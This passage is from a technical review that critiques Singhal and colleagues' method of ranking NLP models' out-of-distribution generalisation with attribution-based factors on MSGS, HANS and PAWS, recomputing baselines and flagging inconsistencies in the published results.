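The factor with LIME attributions was the best method on all three tasks, but it beat probe accuracy by only 1.9, 0.4 and 3.6 percentage points. In Singhal and colleagues' results, SHAP beat probe accuracy only on the adjective task, although they write that the explanation-based methods beat it except for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients did worse than probe accuracy on every task. Whether the factor helped therefore depended on the attribution method, which a developer would have to choose without knowing the true ranking.

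Confidence was close to useless, which is unsurprising, since a model can assign the same confidence to an answer based on "the" as to one based on the verb. The average probability of the true label did about as well as probe accuracy, and slightly better on the adjective task, so part of LIME's gain on that task was available without computing attributions.

Probe accuracy left little room for improvement. Applying the binomial model to all six models, with ties split evenly, gives expected ranking accuracies of about 91%, 96% and 92%, close to the reported values. Random sampling with such widely spaced models is enough to explain the result, though Singhal and colleagues suggest that the regularity of the sentences helped probe accuracy by making the models' behaviour more uniform. On the irregular-past task, over nine tenths of the expected errors come from four of the fifteen pairs,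 those at 49% and 57%, 57% and 68%, 49% and 68%, and 95% and 98%.

### The 95% and 98% models

Singhal and colleagues single out the last of these pairs. The 95% model had no inoculation, and the 98% model had 2% of its training sentences labelled by grammar. The factor ranked the two models correctly on every probe set, while probe accuracy did so on 58%, close to the 61% predicted by the binomial calculation with ties split evenly.

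This is the most striking result on MSGS, and it shows that attributions could add information that correct answers alone don't contain. Two models that both get nearly every sentence right can still differ in how much the verb contributes to their answers, even on sentences that both get right.

But a perfect score on one pair of models is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a factor unrelated to accuracy would have an even chance of achieving it if the factor gave each model a stable value. The 98% model also had extra training on sentences where only the grammar gave the right label, which could well increase the attribution on the verb whether or not it raised accuracy.

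The averages also suggest that the factor did less well on other pairs. Singhal and colleagues don't state which attribution method produced the perfect score. If it was LIME, the difference between 100% and 58% on this pair alone would add 2.8 points to the average over fifteen pairs, or 4.2 points over ten, but the whole gain on the irregular-past task was 1.9 points. The factor must then have done slightly worse than probe accuracy on the remaining pairs, by an average of about one point with fifteen pairs or two and a half with ten. This fits their plot of individual pairs, in which LIME beats probe accuracy on many pairs but falls well behind on a few that are hard to rank. A developer choosing between two strong models might accept that trade-off if the advantage held for more than one close pair.

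### What the designer has to know

Singhal and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. It assumes the designer knows both the linguistic feature and the surface feature. They call this "a generous assumption" and say that knowing both features is almost enough to state the rule behind the dataset.

The assumption also removes the reason for using only ten examples, which was that labelling by hand is laborious. In MSGS, the linguistic feature is the labelling rule, so a designer who can locate the critical word in each sentence, as the factor requires, can also label sentences automatically. Warstadt and colleagues generated their sentences from templates, and the full test set for each task has 10,000. By the earlier estimate, about 200 would be enough to rank even the 95% and 98% models reliably without attributions.

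In entailment, by contrast, a program can find the words that a premise and a hypothesis share, but those words don't determine whether the premise implies the hypothesis. A designer who knows the shortcut may therefore still have to label every example by hand.

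## Entailment and paraphrase tests with one architecture

Singhal and colleagues also tested their method on two tasks where knowing the shortcut doesn't tell the designer the right answer. In the first, models trained on MNLI are tested on the entailment examples of HANS. In the second, models trained to spot duplicate questions are tested on pairs of sentences that contain the same words in a different order. This section covers the models that share an architecture, which are several versions of one pretrained model fine-tuned in different ways.

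### The two test sets

Singhal and colleagues used two parts of HANS and ranked the models on each separately. HANS-SUB tests the subsequence heuristic with sentences like the manager-and-athlete pair. HANS-CON tests the constituent heuristic, by which a premise entails every complete phrase or clause inside it. McCoy and colleagues counted 1,004 MNLI training examples that support this heuristic and 58 that contradict it. In their constituent examples, a word outside the copied clause decides the label:

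| Premise | Hypothesis | Entailed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors. | The banker ran. | yes |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | no |
| The president remembered that the actors performed. | The actors performed. | yes |
| The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. | The lawyer saw the banker. | no |

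A model that always follows the heuristic scores 50% on both parts.

The paraphrase test comes from *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019). One of its pairs, "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?", has the same words but different meanings. The training data, Quora Question Pairs (QQP), contain about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora. Only about 1,000 of these pairs have exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases. A model can therefore do well on QQP by treating shared words as a sign of shared meaning.

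To build PAWS, Zhang and colleagues swapped words or phrases of the same type within a sentence, such as two adjectives or two place names, and used a language model to discard unnatural sentences. Human annotators corrected the grammar, and five raters judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. The researchers kept the pairs on which at least four raters agreed. The part built from Quora questions has 12,665 pairs, 677 of them for evaluation. Of the pairs, 31.3% are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "paraphrase" scores about 31%.

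BERT behaved almost like such a model in 2019. After training on QQP, it classified 90.5% of QQP pairs correctly but only 33.5% of PAWS pairs. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training data raised its PAWS accuracy to 85.0% and left its QQP accuracy unchanged. With the same addition, a model that represents a sentence mainly as an unordered collection of words improved only from 29% to 30% on PAWS.

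### Ten models from two starting points

For HANS, Singhal and colleagues took a public RoBERTa-large model already fine-tuned on MNLI and trained it briefly on HANS examples.

| Updates on HANS examples | Accuracy on HANS-SUB | Accuracy on HANS-CON |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 66.8% | 57.8% |
| 25 | 69.9% | 58.7% |
| 50 | 79.5% | 62.5% |
| 75 | 87.1% | 70.1% |
| 100 | 96.7% | 97.6% |
| 150 | 99.8% | 99.4% |

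The main text mentions five inoculated models, so the rankings cover ten pairs, or fifteen if they include the starting model. On HANS-CON, accuracy jumps by 27.5 points between 75 and 100 updates. Most pairs there are either a very good model and a poor one, which are easy to rank, or two poor models with similar scores. The two weakest models differ by only 0.9 points.

The PAWS test uses four versions of RoBERTa-base, with accuracies of 35.0%, 69.0%, 82.8% and 90.8%. The weakest was trained without PAWS data. Training that model further on batches of only PAWS examples produced the 69.0% model. The two best were trained on QQP with 2% PAWS examples mixed in.

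### Factors for pairs of sentences

Singhal and colleagues defined seven factors for these tasks. They say that these are all the factors they tried, and that they designed them by looking at attribution patterns on various datasets. Three are general:

- **MAX-DIFF** is the highest attribution in the first sentence minus the highest in the second.
- **SUM-DIFF** is the total attribution on the first sentence minus the total on the second.
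- **FIRST-TOK** is the attribution on the first separator, a marker in the model's input that shows where a sentence ends.

The other four relate to a known shortcut:

- **INDEX-DIFF** is the difference between the attributions on shared words in the two sentences. Singhal and colleagues also list it as a general factor, but it targets the subsequence heuristic because it looks at the copied words.
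- **CONST** is the attribution on the control words of the premise, such as "Unless".
- **SWAP-AVG** is the average attribution on all swapped words.
- **SWAP-MAX-DIFF** takes the swapped word with the largest attribution in each sentence and subtracts the second value from the first.

Suppose a model wrongly answers "paraphrase" for the pair about good and bad people. The attributions below are invented for illustration, and positive numbers favour "paraphrase".

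| Sentence | Can | a | first adjective | person | become | second adjective | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can a bad person become good? | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Can a good person become bad? | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

The swapped words are the four adjectives, so

$$\text{SWAP-AVG} = \frac{0.07 + 0.05 + 0.09 + 0.03}{4} = 0.06.$$

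SWAP-MAX-DIFF is 0.07 − 0.09 = −0.02, MAX-DIFF is 0.08 − 0.09 = −0.01, and SUM-DIFF is 0.23 − 0.19 = 0.04. If INDEX-DIFF just subtracts the totals on the shared words, it is also 0.04, because every word is shared. But Singhal and colleagues report different results for INDEX-DIFF and SUM-DIFF on PAWS, so their calculation must involve something the short definition leaves out.

It is also unclear which direction should count as reliance on the shortcut. A model that correctly answers "not a paraphrase" because the adjectives changed places might put even more attribution on them, but in favour of the opposite label. Its SWAP-AVG could then be 0.09, and it would rank below the model that got the pair wrong if high values are taken to mean poor generalisation. CONST has a similar problem. A model that relies on "Unless" isn't following the constituent heuristic, so the factor seems to need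 a minus sign, like the one in the MSGS factor. Singhal and colleagues describe both factors only in words and don't specify a sign for either.

### Small gains with SHAP

The table gives the ranking accuracy for probe sets of ten examples, with SHAP attributions.

| Method | HANS-SUB | HANS-CON | PAWS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe accuracy | 90.6% | 81.6% | 88.7% |
| Confidence | 40.4% | 52.8% | 9.2% |
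| Average probability of the true label | 20.2% | 38.9% | 34.9% |
| INDEX-DIFF | 91.3% | 68.6% | 60.5% |
| CONST | – | 87.1% | – |
| SWAP-AVG | – | – | 91.4% |
| SWAP-MAX-DIFF | – | – | 76.2% |
| FIRST-TOK | 50.4% | 55.6% | 74.3% |
| SUM-DIFF | 60.0% | 75.2% | 56.6% |
| MAX-DIFF | 69.2% | 50.6% | 65.9% |

On each test set, one factor aimed at the relevant shortcut predicted generalisation better than probe accuracy did, by 2.7 points on PAWS, 0.7 on HANS-SUB and 5.5 on HANS-CON. Singhal and colleagues conclude that the right factor is meaningfully informative about generalisation even in these more realistic settings.

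MAX-DIFF, SUM-DIFF and FIRST-TOK did worse than probe accuracy on every test set, by between 6 and 40 points. INDEX-DIFF also did clearly worse on the two sets it wasn't aimed at. A developer who didn't know the shortcut would therefore have done better to use probe accuracy. Knowing the shortcut wasn't always enough to beat probe accuracy, since SWAP-MAX-DIFF uses the same swapped words as SWAP-AVG and fell 12.5 points short.

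All three gains are smaller than a method would get by going from always wrong to always right on a single pair of models. That change is worth 16.7 points on PAWS, where four models form six pairs, and 6.7 or 10 points on HANS, depending on whether the starting model is included. Singhal and colleagues mark statistically significant gains on MSGS but report no significance test here.

The size of the gain on HANS-SUB also depends on a baseline that is hard to reproduce. With independent errors and ties split evenly, the binomial calculation gives an expected probe accuracy of 88% on PAWS and 81% on HANS-CON with all six models, both close to the reported figures. On HANS-SUB it gives 82%, compared with the reported 90.6%. Even if each better model were right on every example that a worse one got right, the expected accuracy would be only 87%. Counting every tie as correct would give 91%,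 but it isn't clear why ties would be treated differently on this set. The 600 sampled examples may instead have been unusually favourable. If the reported baseline is too high, the true advantage of INDEX-DIFF could be four to nine points instead of 0.7.

### The choice of attribution method

Singhal and colleagues chose to present the SHAP results because SHAP performed best in their experiments in this setting. Their appendix gives the results for the other two methods, and the gains on HANS disappear there:

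| Factor and test set | Probe accuracy | SHAP | LIME | Integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWAP-AVG, PAWS | 88.7% | 91.4% | 98.2% | 85.6% |
| SWAP-MAX-DIFF, PAWS | 88.7% | 76.2% | 80.6% | 84.3% |
| INDEX-DIFF, HANS-SUB | 90.6% | 91.3% | 88.5% | 85.8% |
| CONST, HANS-CON | 81.6% | 87.1% | 79.4% | 79.2% |

Only SHAP beat probe accuracy on either HANS set. Integrated gradients did worse than probe accuracy on every test set. LIME did about two points worse on both HANS sets but 9.5 points better on PAWS, the largest gain in any of the single-architecture experiments.

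The LIME result on PAWS deserves more weight than the others. An average of 98.2% over six pairs means that the worst pair was in the right order on at least 89% of the probe sets. By the binomial calculation, probe accuracy would order the 82.8% and 90.8% models correctly only about 69% of the time, and the 69.0% and 82.8% models about 76% of the time. SWAP-AVG with LIME thus reliably ordered models that accuracy on ten examples often puts in the wrong order. However, there are only four models, and an unrelated factor with stable values would put all four in the right order one time in 24.

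A developer who had seen only the MSGS results would probably have chosen LIME, the best method there. That choice would have helped on PAWS and hurt slightly on HANS. Across the three test sets, SWAP-AVG, INDEX-DIFF and CONST average 88.7% with LIME and 89.9% with SHAP, against 87.0% for probe accuracy. But the LIME and SHAP averages apply only if the developer also picked SWAP-AVG over SWAP-MAX-DIFF. In Singhal and colleagues' results, four of the 45 combinations of factor, attribution method and test set beat probe accuracy.

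The general factors don't improve with the other attribution methods. None of them beats probe accuracy on any test set, although FIRST-TOK with LIME comes close on HANS-CON (81.3% against 81.6%). In two cases, a general factor beats the best hand-designed one. FIRST-TOK with LIME beats CONST on HANS-CON, although nothing about the constituent heuristic suggests that the attribution on a separator should measure it. MAX-DIFF with integrated gradients beats SWAP-AVG on PAWS (86.9% against 85.6%).

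*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) found a similar problem with choices made in hindsight in research on prompts. It tested methods for choosing prompts and training settings without extra held-out examples. On average, these methods did only slightly better than random choice and much worse than selection with held-out examples. The task is different, but a developer with ten labelled examples faces the same difficulty in choosing between LIME and SHAP, or between SWAP-AVG and SWAP-MAX-DIFF.

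### A confidence ranking that came out backwards

Singhal and colleagues call the confidence baseline near random, which is fair for the two HANS sets (40.4% and 52.8%) but not for PAWS (9.2%). A score that low means that ranking the models by confidence consistently put them in the wrong order.

Assuming the baseline ranks more confident models higher, the less accurate model was the more confident one in about 91% of comparisons. The shortcut may explain this. A model that matches words would treat two questions with identical words as the clearest paraphrases, so it would answer with high confidence and usually be wrong. Once a model starts to use word order as well, the evidence conflicts and its confidence might be lower.

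Ranking the least confident model first would have scored 90.8% on PAWS. This is better than probe accuracy and almost as good as SWAP-AVG with SHAP, and it needs no labels or attributions. However, a developer would have needed a reason to reverse the ranking, and the same reversal would have scored only about 60% on HANS-SUB and 47% on HANS-CON.

This result also raises a doubt about what SWAP-AVG measures. A more confident model tends to have more SHAP attribution on all the input words, including the swapped ones. SWAP-AVG could therefore rank the PAWS models well largely because it rises with confidence, even if the swapped words had no special role. Dividing SWAP-AVG by the total attribution, or comparing it with the average over words that weren't swapped, would test this, but Singhal and colleagues don't report either check. Confidence alone is less likely to explain the LIME result,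 because 98.2% is well above the 90.8% that the reversed confidence ranking achieves.

The results for the average probability of the true label are harder to explain. This measure did about as well as probe accuracy on MSGS, with 90% to 93%, but scored below chance on all three sets here. It should rise with accuracy. If each PAWS model is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, the 35.0% model gives the true label an average probability of at most 50%, and the other three models give it at least 50%. That alone should put three of the six pairs in the right order on most probe sets, so the score should be nearly 50% even if the other three pairs were always wrong, but the reported score is 34.9%.

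The models' confidence may differ a great deal between right and wrong answers. Or the calculation may have ranked high values last, as it does for factors. The true-label scores would then be 65%, 80% and 61%, all above chance, as one would expect. If the same happened with the confidence baseline, the more confident PAWS models were the more accurate ones, and the word-matching explanation would be wrong. Singhal and colleagues don't discuss the low scores, so this is a guess. On either reading, confidence was highly informative about the order of the PAWS models.

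### Why inoculated models suit the method

Singhal and colleagues suggest that factors do well in these experiments because a factor is a kind of signature of the model, and inoculation changes the model's behaviour directly, which changes the signature in a regular way. The architecture and tokenisation stay the same, which removes two reasons why attributions from different models might not be comparable.

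The HANS models are a favourable test because they share a starting point and training settings, and differ only in the number of updates. Accuracy on both HANS sets rises with every step from 0 to 150 updates. Any quantity that steadily rises or falls during this training, such as the number of updates itself, would therefore rank the models perfectly once its sign was right, even if it had nothing to do with the heuristic. Models that a developer collects from different sources are unlikely to differ only in how long they were trained.

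It is also unclear how much the inoculated models gave up the shortcut and how much they learned the patterns of the test set. When McCoy and colleagues asked people to judge a sample of HANS, crowd workers got 76% right and three trained linguists got 97%. RoBERTa-large started below the crowd workers and reached the linguists' level after 100 small updates, which seems quick for a general improvement in understanding sentences. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* reports equally fast recoveries, with 100 examples closing over 90% of the gap on two entailment tests. On a numerical reasoning test, 100 examples closed the whole gap for one model, but its accuracy on the original data fell substantially, and three simple rules were enough to score over 80% on the test.

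McCoy and colleagues found a clearer case with BERT. They added HANS-like examples to its training data but left out the templates in which the hypothesis repeats a clause that follows a word like "Because" or "Unless". On these templates, the retrained model was right in 100% of the "Unless" cases and 3% of the "Because" cases. It had switched from predicting that such clauses are entailed to predicting that they aren't. Singhal and colleagues' models may have been trained on both kinds of example, and so could have learned the difference. But a large attribution on the control word, which CONST measures, would not by itself show whether a model has learned the difference or replaced one shortcut with another.

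Inoculation need not harm performance on familiar data. When McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like examples to BERT's training, its MNLI accuracy went from 84.1% to 84.4%. Singhal and colleagues report only the OOD accuracy of their inoculated models, so these models may not all have scored similarly on MNLI or QQP. The model that scored 69.0% on PAWS is the most doubtful case, because its last stage of training used no QQP data.

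### Reusing a factor that has worked before

Since a developer can't be sure of choosing the best factor, Singhal and colleagues recommend probe accuracy as a reliable coarse measure. They suggest that a developer could still consider a factor alongside accuracy, or use a factor that has already ranked models well in a domain to rank new models there. They expect factors to carry over to new models, even if not to new datasets.

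The first suggestion is reasonable, since a factor might help break ties between models that get the same number of examples right. Singhal and colleagues don't test such a combination.

The second would avoid choosing a factor in hindsight, but validating a factor requires knowing the true accuracy of several models in the new domain, which takes a large labelled test set. A developer who has one can run the new models on it directly. A validated factor would still be useful if that test set were no longer available or if the new models had been trained on it. It might also help if the domain changed slightly and the developer had plenty of new examples but no labels.

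In the single-architecture experiments, Singhal and colleagues used the same models to choose SHAP, identify the best factors and report the results. To show that a factor carries over to new models, researchers would need to choose the factor and the attribution method on one group of models, then apply them unchanged to another.

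## Ranking models with different architectures

A developer's candidates may come from different model families, each with its own pretraining method, vocabulary and internal design. Singhal and colleagues therefore also compared RoBERTa with ELECTRA and DeBERTa, two other pretrained models of the BERT type. ELECTRA is pretrained to spot words that a second, smaller network has replaced. DeBERTa represents a word's content and position separately.

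### The pooled test

For HANS, Singhal and colleagues used the RoBERTa-large model without extra HANS training and public versions of ELECTRA and DeBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI. For PAWS, they trained their own ELECTRA and DeBERTa models and had several RoBERTa-base models to choose from.

| Test set | RoBERTa | ELECTRA | DeBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HANS-SUB | 66.8% | 63.5% | 62.7% |
| HANS-CON | 57.8% | 72.5% | 65.7% |
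| PAWS | 35.0% to 90.8%, depending on the version | 80.5% | 71.8% |

Three models form three pairs on each test set. The pooled results, with SHAP attributions and probe sets of ten examples, were:

| Method | Ranking accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| SUM-DIFF | 83.1% |
| INDEX-DIFF | 83.0% |
| Set-dependent factor | 75.5% |
| MAX-DIFF | 72.6% |
| GUESS | 72.0% |
| FIRST-TOK | 69.4% |
| Probe accuracy | 61.0% |

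Every factor beat probe accuracy when the models had different architectures, two of them by 22 points. With a single architecture, MAX-DIFF, SUM-DIFF and FIRST-TOK did worse than probe accuracy on every test set, and INDEX-DIFF beat it only on HANS-SUB. The "set-dependent" factor, presumably the one designed for each dataset, did worse than INDEX-DIFF and SUM-DIFF.

Probe accuracy ranked the models poorly, largely because their scores are close. On HANS-SUB, all three are within about four points of each other. The binomial calculation, with ties split evenly, gives an average of about 61% for the six HANS pairs.

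The paper describes the GUESS baseline only as the expected result of choosing a best model and then guessing at random in a way consistent with that choice. If the best model were also chosen at random, the result would be 50%, so GUESS's 72% requires some knowledge of which model is good. The baseline may always put ELECTRA first and guess the order of the other two, which would score 72.2% provided the RoBERTa model used for PAWS is weaker than ELECTRA.

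A rule that correctly identified the best model on each test set and ranked the other two at random would score 83.3%. INDEX-DIFF and SUM-DIFF scored no higher.

Three pairs per test set are weak evidence for any factor. A factor with stable values unrelated to accuracy would still rank three models perfectly one time in six. Pooling three test sets helps less than it seems to if a factor mainly reflects the model family, because the factor then tends to rank the models in the same order on every test set. Always ranking ELECTRA first, DeBERTa second and RoBERTa last would score 78% over the nine pairs, again assuming that RoBERTa is weak on PAWS. Singhal and colleagues caution that a factor can more easily do well by chance with so few pairs.

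### Five pairs on PAWS

They then compared individual pairs of PAWS models from different families. R1 and R2 are RoBERTa models with accuracies of 69.7% and 82.9%, apparently the same models listed elsewhere in the paper at 69.0% and 82.8%. In the table below, each column names the more accurate model first, and each entry is the share of probe sets on which the method ranked that model higher. The gaps and averages are calculated from the published figures.

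| Method | ELECTRA over R1 | DeBERTa over R1 | R2 over ELECTRA | R2 over DeBERTa | ELECTRA over DeBERTa | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gap in true accuracy (points) | 10.8 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 11.1 | 8.7 | |
| Probe accuracy | 77.4% | 54.6% | 55.2% | 67.2% | 64.4% | 63.8% |
| SWAP-AVG | 93.4% | 93.4% | 65.0% | 47.6% | 17.0% | 63.3% |
| SWAP-MAX-DIFF | 57.6% | 57.6% | 70.6% | 65.6% | 42.6% | 58.8% |
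| SUM-DIFF | 99.8% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 88.0% | 57.6% |
| INDEX-DIFF | 0% | 0% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 15.0% | 42.8% |
| FIRST-TOK | 1.2% | 100% | 99.6% | 0% | 0% | 40.2% |
| MAX-DIFF | 63.2% | 63.2% | 39.2% | 4.8% | 0.2% | 34.1% |

No factor beats probe accuracy on average. SWAP-AVG comes within half a point of it, while the two factors that did best in the pooled test score 6 and 21 points lower. The average for probe accuracy is almost exactly what is expected from the binomial calculation (about 64%).

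Half of the thirty factor entries are below 5% or above 95%. In those fifteen cases, the factor favoured the same model on nearly every probe set, but in nine of them it was the wrong model. Ten examples are therefore enough for some factors to distinguish two models almost always, but not to identify which one generalises better.

The entries also imply an order of the four models for each factor. Singhal and colleagues don't spell these orders out, so what follows is a reading of their published table:

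| Ranked by | Best to worst |
| --- | --- |
| True accuracy | R2, ELECTRA, DeBERTa, R1 |
| INDEX-DIFF | both RoBERTas, DeBERTa, ELECTRA |
| SUM-DIFF | ELECTRA, DeBERTa, both RoBERTas |
| FIRST-TOK | DeBERTa, both RoBERTas, ELECTRA |

All three factors rank the two RoBERTa models next to each other, although R1 is the worst of the four models and R2 the best. The factors seem to reflect model family rather than OOD accuracy. Because ELECTRA and DeBERTa both lie between R1 and R2 in accuracy, any factor that ranks the RoBERTas next to each other must get exactly two of the four pairs of a RoBERTa and another model right. On average, the three factors get 49.8%, 50.0% and 50.2% of those pairs right. Their overall averages differ mostly because of the only other pair with different architectures, ELECTRA against DeBERTa.

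SWAP-AVG, by contrast, correctly ranks R1 below both ELECTRA and DeBERTa on 93.4% of the probe sets, and it doesn't rank R2 the same way, so it may carry some information about accuracy across families. However, it also ranks DeBERTa above ELECTRA on 83% of the probe sets, although ELECTRA is almost nine points better.

### Problems with the published figures

Singhal and colleagues write that R1 and ELECTRA have similar OOD accuracy, as do DeBERTa and R2, and that the other three pairs are further apart. But in their figures, the close pairs are R1 with DeBERTa and ELECTRA with R2, and the two pairs they call similar have the largest gaps. The text would match the figures if the accuracies of ELECTRA and DeBERTa were swapped. However, the mistake is probably in the text, because probe accuracy is near 50% on exactly the pairs that are close in the figures.

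The true order of the close pairs is uncertain. With 677 test examples, and assuming independent errors, the gaps of 2.1 and 2.4 points have standard errors of about 2.5 and 2.1 points. This uncertainty matters a lot for factors that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. If R1 were actually slightly better than DeBERTa, the average for INDEX-DIFF would rise from 42.8% to 62.8%.

Three factors also have identical entries in the first two columns: 93.4% for SWAP-AVG, 57.6% for SWAP-MAX-DIFF and 63.2% for MAX-DIFF. This is odd for MAX-DIFF, which puts DeBERTa above ELECTRA on 99.8% of the probe sets, because R1 would almost never be able to rank between them. A copying error seems more likely, and it would make the averages for these factors unreliable. The three factors that keep the RoBERTas together don't have this problem.

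The pooled test results are hard to reconcile with those from the five pairs. If the RoBERTa model in the pool was R1, INDEX-DIFF could have scored at most 68.3% over nine pairs, even with a perfect result on HANS. If it was R2, SUM-DIFF could have scored at most 76.4%. The published scores are 83.0% and 83.1%, so neither R1 nor R2 is consistent with them.

Both scores are possible if the version with 35.0% accuracy was used, and the table's caption says that the models were not inoculated. But probe accuracy would then separate that version from ELECTRA and DeBERTa nearly every time, and the binomial calculation gives a pooled baseline of about 70%, not the reported 61.0%. The caption is also inaccurate for the other two PAWS models, since Singhal and colleagues trained both on batches of PAWS examples. The results for the five pairs are easier to check and deserve more weight than the pooled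 results.

### A ranking that doesn't transfer

The table can also be used to test the suggestion that a factor which has ranked some models well can rank new ones in the same domain. Suppose a developer knows the true accuracy of R2, ELECTRA and DeBERTa on PAWS, and trusts INDEX-DIFF because it correctly puts R2 first on 99.6% of the probe sets. INDEX-DIFF then ranks a new model, R1, above ELECTRA and DeBERTa on every probe set, although R1 is less accurate than both. If the developer starts with R1, ELECTRA and DeBERTa instead, SUM-DIFF ranks them very well but then puts R2 last, although R2 is the most accurate of the four.

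Singhal and colleagues made their suggestion after the tests with one architecture, and it may still hold for models that share an architecture. These cases show that validation on one pair of model families can fail to carry over to another model from one of those families.

They explain this by describing a factor as a "scalar signature" of a model's feature space, a single number that summarises how the model represents and uses the relevant features. Across inoculated versions of one model, these signatures can correlate with accuracy. Models from different families have fundamentally different feature spaces, so their signatures still differ, but the differences may have little to do with accuracy.

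This explanation fits the results well but hasn't been tested. Singhal and colleagues think the strong distinctions show that factors extract meaningful information about a model. For some factors, that information could be as trivial as the model's input format. A direct test would have compared several ELECTRA and DeBERTa models with different OOD accuracies, to see whether a factor's value varies more within a family or between families.

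### Why scores from different models may not be comparable

Different models can split the same text into different tokens. *diagNNose* (2020), which presents a library for analysing language models, notes that RoBERTa's tokeniser splits "confuses" into "conf" and "uses" but leaves "confuse" whole. When a word is split, its attribution may be spread over the pieces. *DePass* (2025), which introduces an attribution method, reports this and lets users add up the attributions of the pieces.

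Whether splitting a word into pieces affects a factor depends on the factor's formula. Suppose a swapped word has an attribution of 0.12 in one model, while another model splits it into two pieces with attributions of 0.07 and 0.05. A sum would be 0.12 for both models. An average over tokens, as in SWAP-AVG, would be 0.12 for the first model and 0.06 for the second, and a maximum, as in MAX-DIFF, would be 0.12 and 0.07. Adding up the pieces' attributions before computing the factor would remove most of this difference.

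Tokenisation can't explain all the PAWS results, though. The DeBERTa version used there has essentially the same vocabulary as RoBERTa, yet SUM-DIFF, INDEX-DIFF and FIRST-TOK separate DeBERTa from both RoBERTa models on almost every probe set. The models also differ in their standard input formats. RoBERTa's has two separator tokens between the sentences, while ELECTRA's and DeBERTa's have one. FIRST-TOK uses only the first separator token, so it may capture all the attribution on the boundary in ELECTRA and DeBERTa but only part of it in RoBERTa.

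The scale of the scores is a further problem. SHAP scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the real input and its output when the words are hidden. Suppose two models both give "paraphrase" a probability of 0.95 on a pair of questions, but with all the words hidden, one gives it 0.50 and the other 0.90. The first model's scores then add up to 0.45 and the second's to only 0.05. If 60% of each total falls on the first question and 40% on the second, SUM-DIFF is 0.09 for the first model and 0.01 for the second, even though the split is the same. A model's output with the words hidden may vary little between examples, so the difference in scale could produce a stable ranking unrelated to the shortcut.

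*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) found a related problem in a score that measures how faithful attributions are. The score is the average drop in the model's output as words are removed in order of their attribution. The paper gives an example of two linear models, each with four inputs and an output of 1.0. In one model the inputs contribute 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and in the other 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Even with exactly correct attributions, the first model scores 0.75 and the second 0.90, because the second depends on fewer inputs.

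They then tested twelve language models with four architectures. On the same dataset, the highest score that any ordering of the words could reach averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. Rescaling each score by the model's limits changed which models looked most faithful. Their result concerns a faithfulness score, but a factor is also computed from attributions and compared across models. Singhal and colleagues report no comparable rescaling for factors.

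Models can differ in this way even within the BERT family. *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (2025) compared ordinary BERT with three versions pretrained partly or wholly on legal text. On one legal dataset, two of the specialised models had much larger positive attributions than BERT. On another, BERT's average attributions were strongly negative. Attributions tended to be negative on examples a model classified correctly and positive on examples it misclassified. This pattern was very clear for BERT but barely visible for one of the specialised models. A factor based on raw attributions could therefore rank such models in opposite orders on different datasets.

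Dividing each model's attributions by their total would make the scales more similar, but it would also change what counts as reliance. Singhal and colleagues don't report how normalisation affects the cross-architecture ranking.

### Generative models

The comparison is harder with the generative models that most developers now use. A classifier gives one probability for each label, while a generative model produces its answer one token at a time. *Explaining Pre-Trained Language Models with Attribution Scores* (2024) had to read attributions at a classification token for fine-tuned BERT-type models, at a masked word for prompted ones, and at the predicted token for generative models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists two open difficulties for large language models: choosing which output to explain, and choosing whether to score tokens, sentences or whole documents.

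These choices can change the result considerably. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) applied integrated gradients to the answers that one generative model, OLMoE-1B-7B, gave to 120 factual questions. On average, the question received only 25% of the total absolute attribution, the system prompt 10%, and the tokens the model had already generated 29%. The remaining 36% went to the tokens that mark up the conversation, much of it to the marker at the start of the text. A one-word answer such as "yes" has no earlier generated tokens, so their share would disappear, but the markup would remain. This markup differs between model families, much as the separators differ between RoBERTa and ELECTRA.

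Nguyen also explained the same output token's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability), its probability and its log probability. The resulting rankings of the prompt tokens had rank correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Two developers could therefore apply the same factor to the same models and get different results if one explained the logit and the other explained the probability.

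Normalising by the total may not work for these models either. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many small sub-networks. Integrated gradients attributions should add up to the change in the output, but on OLMoE the median discrepancy was still 47% with 200 steps. Holding the choice of sub-networks fixed reduced it to 17%. The attributions were still useful within the model. For 91% of the targets, removing tokens in the order the attributions gave lowered the output more than removing them in a random order. The discrepancy becomes a problem when a developer compares the size of these attributions with the size of those from another model.

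The amount of computation is probably a smaller obstacle here. Ten examples with one-word answers need only 200 to 3,000 gradient computations per model, at the usual 20 to 300 steps per example, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes integrated gradients as requiring too much computation for a model with a trillion parameters. Developers also need access to the model's weights, which companies often don't provide.

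### Later tests of the idea

A short literature search found no studies that replicate the cross-architecture experiment or apply factor ranking to generative models from 2025 or 2026. Such studies may exist, but the comparison of RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa remains the main direct evidence.

The closest later study ranks models by their reliance on shortcuts without using attributions. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared ten question-answering models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, DeBERTa and T5. All were trained on SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer is a passage from a given text. For each of five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question, they split the SQuAD validation set into examples that the shortcut solves and examples that it doesn't. They measured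 a model's reliance on the shortcut as the relative drop in its accuracy from the first group to the second.

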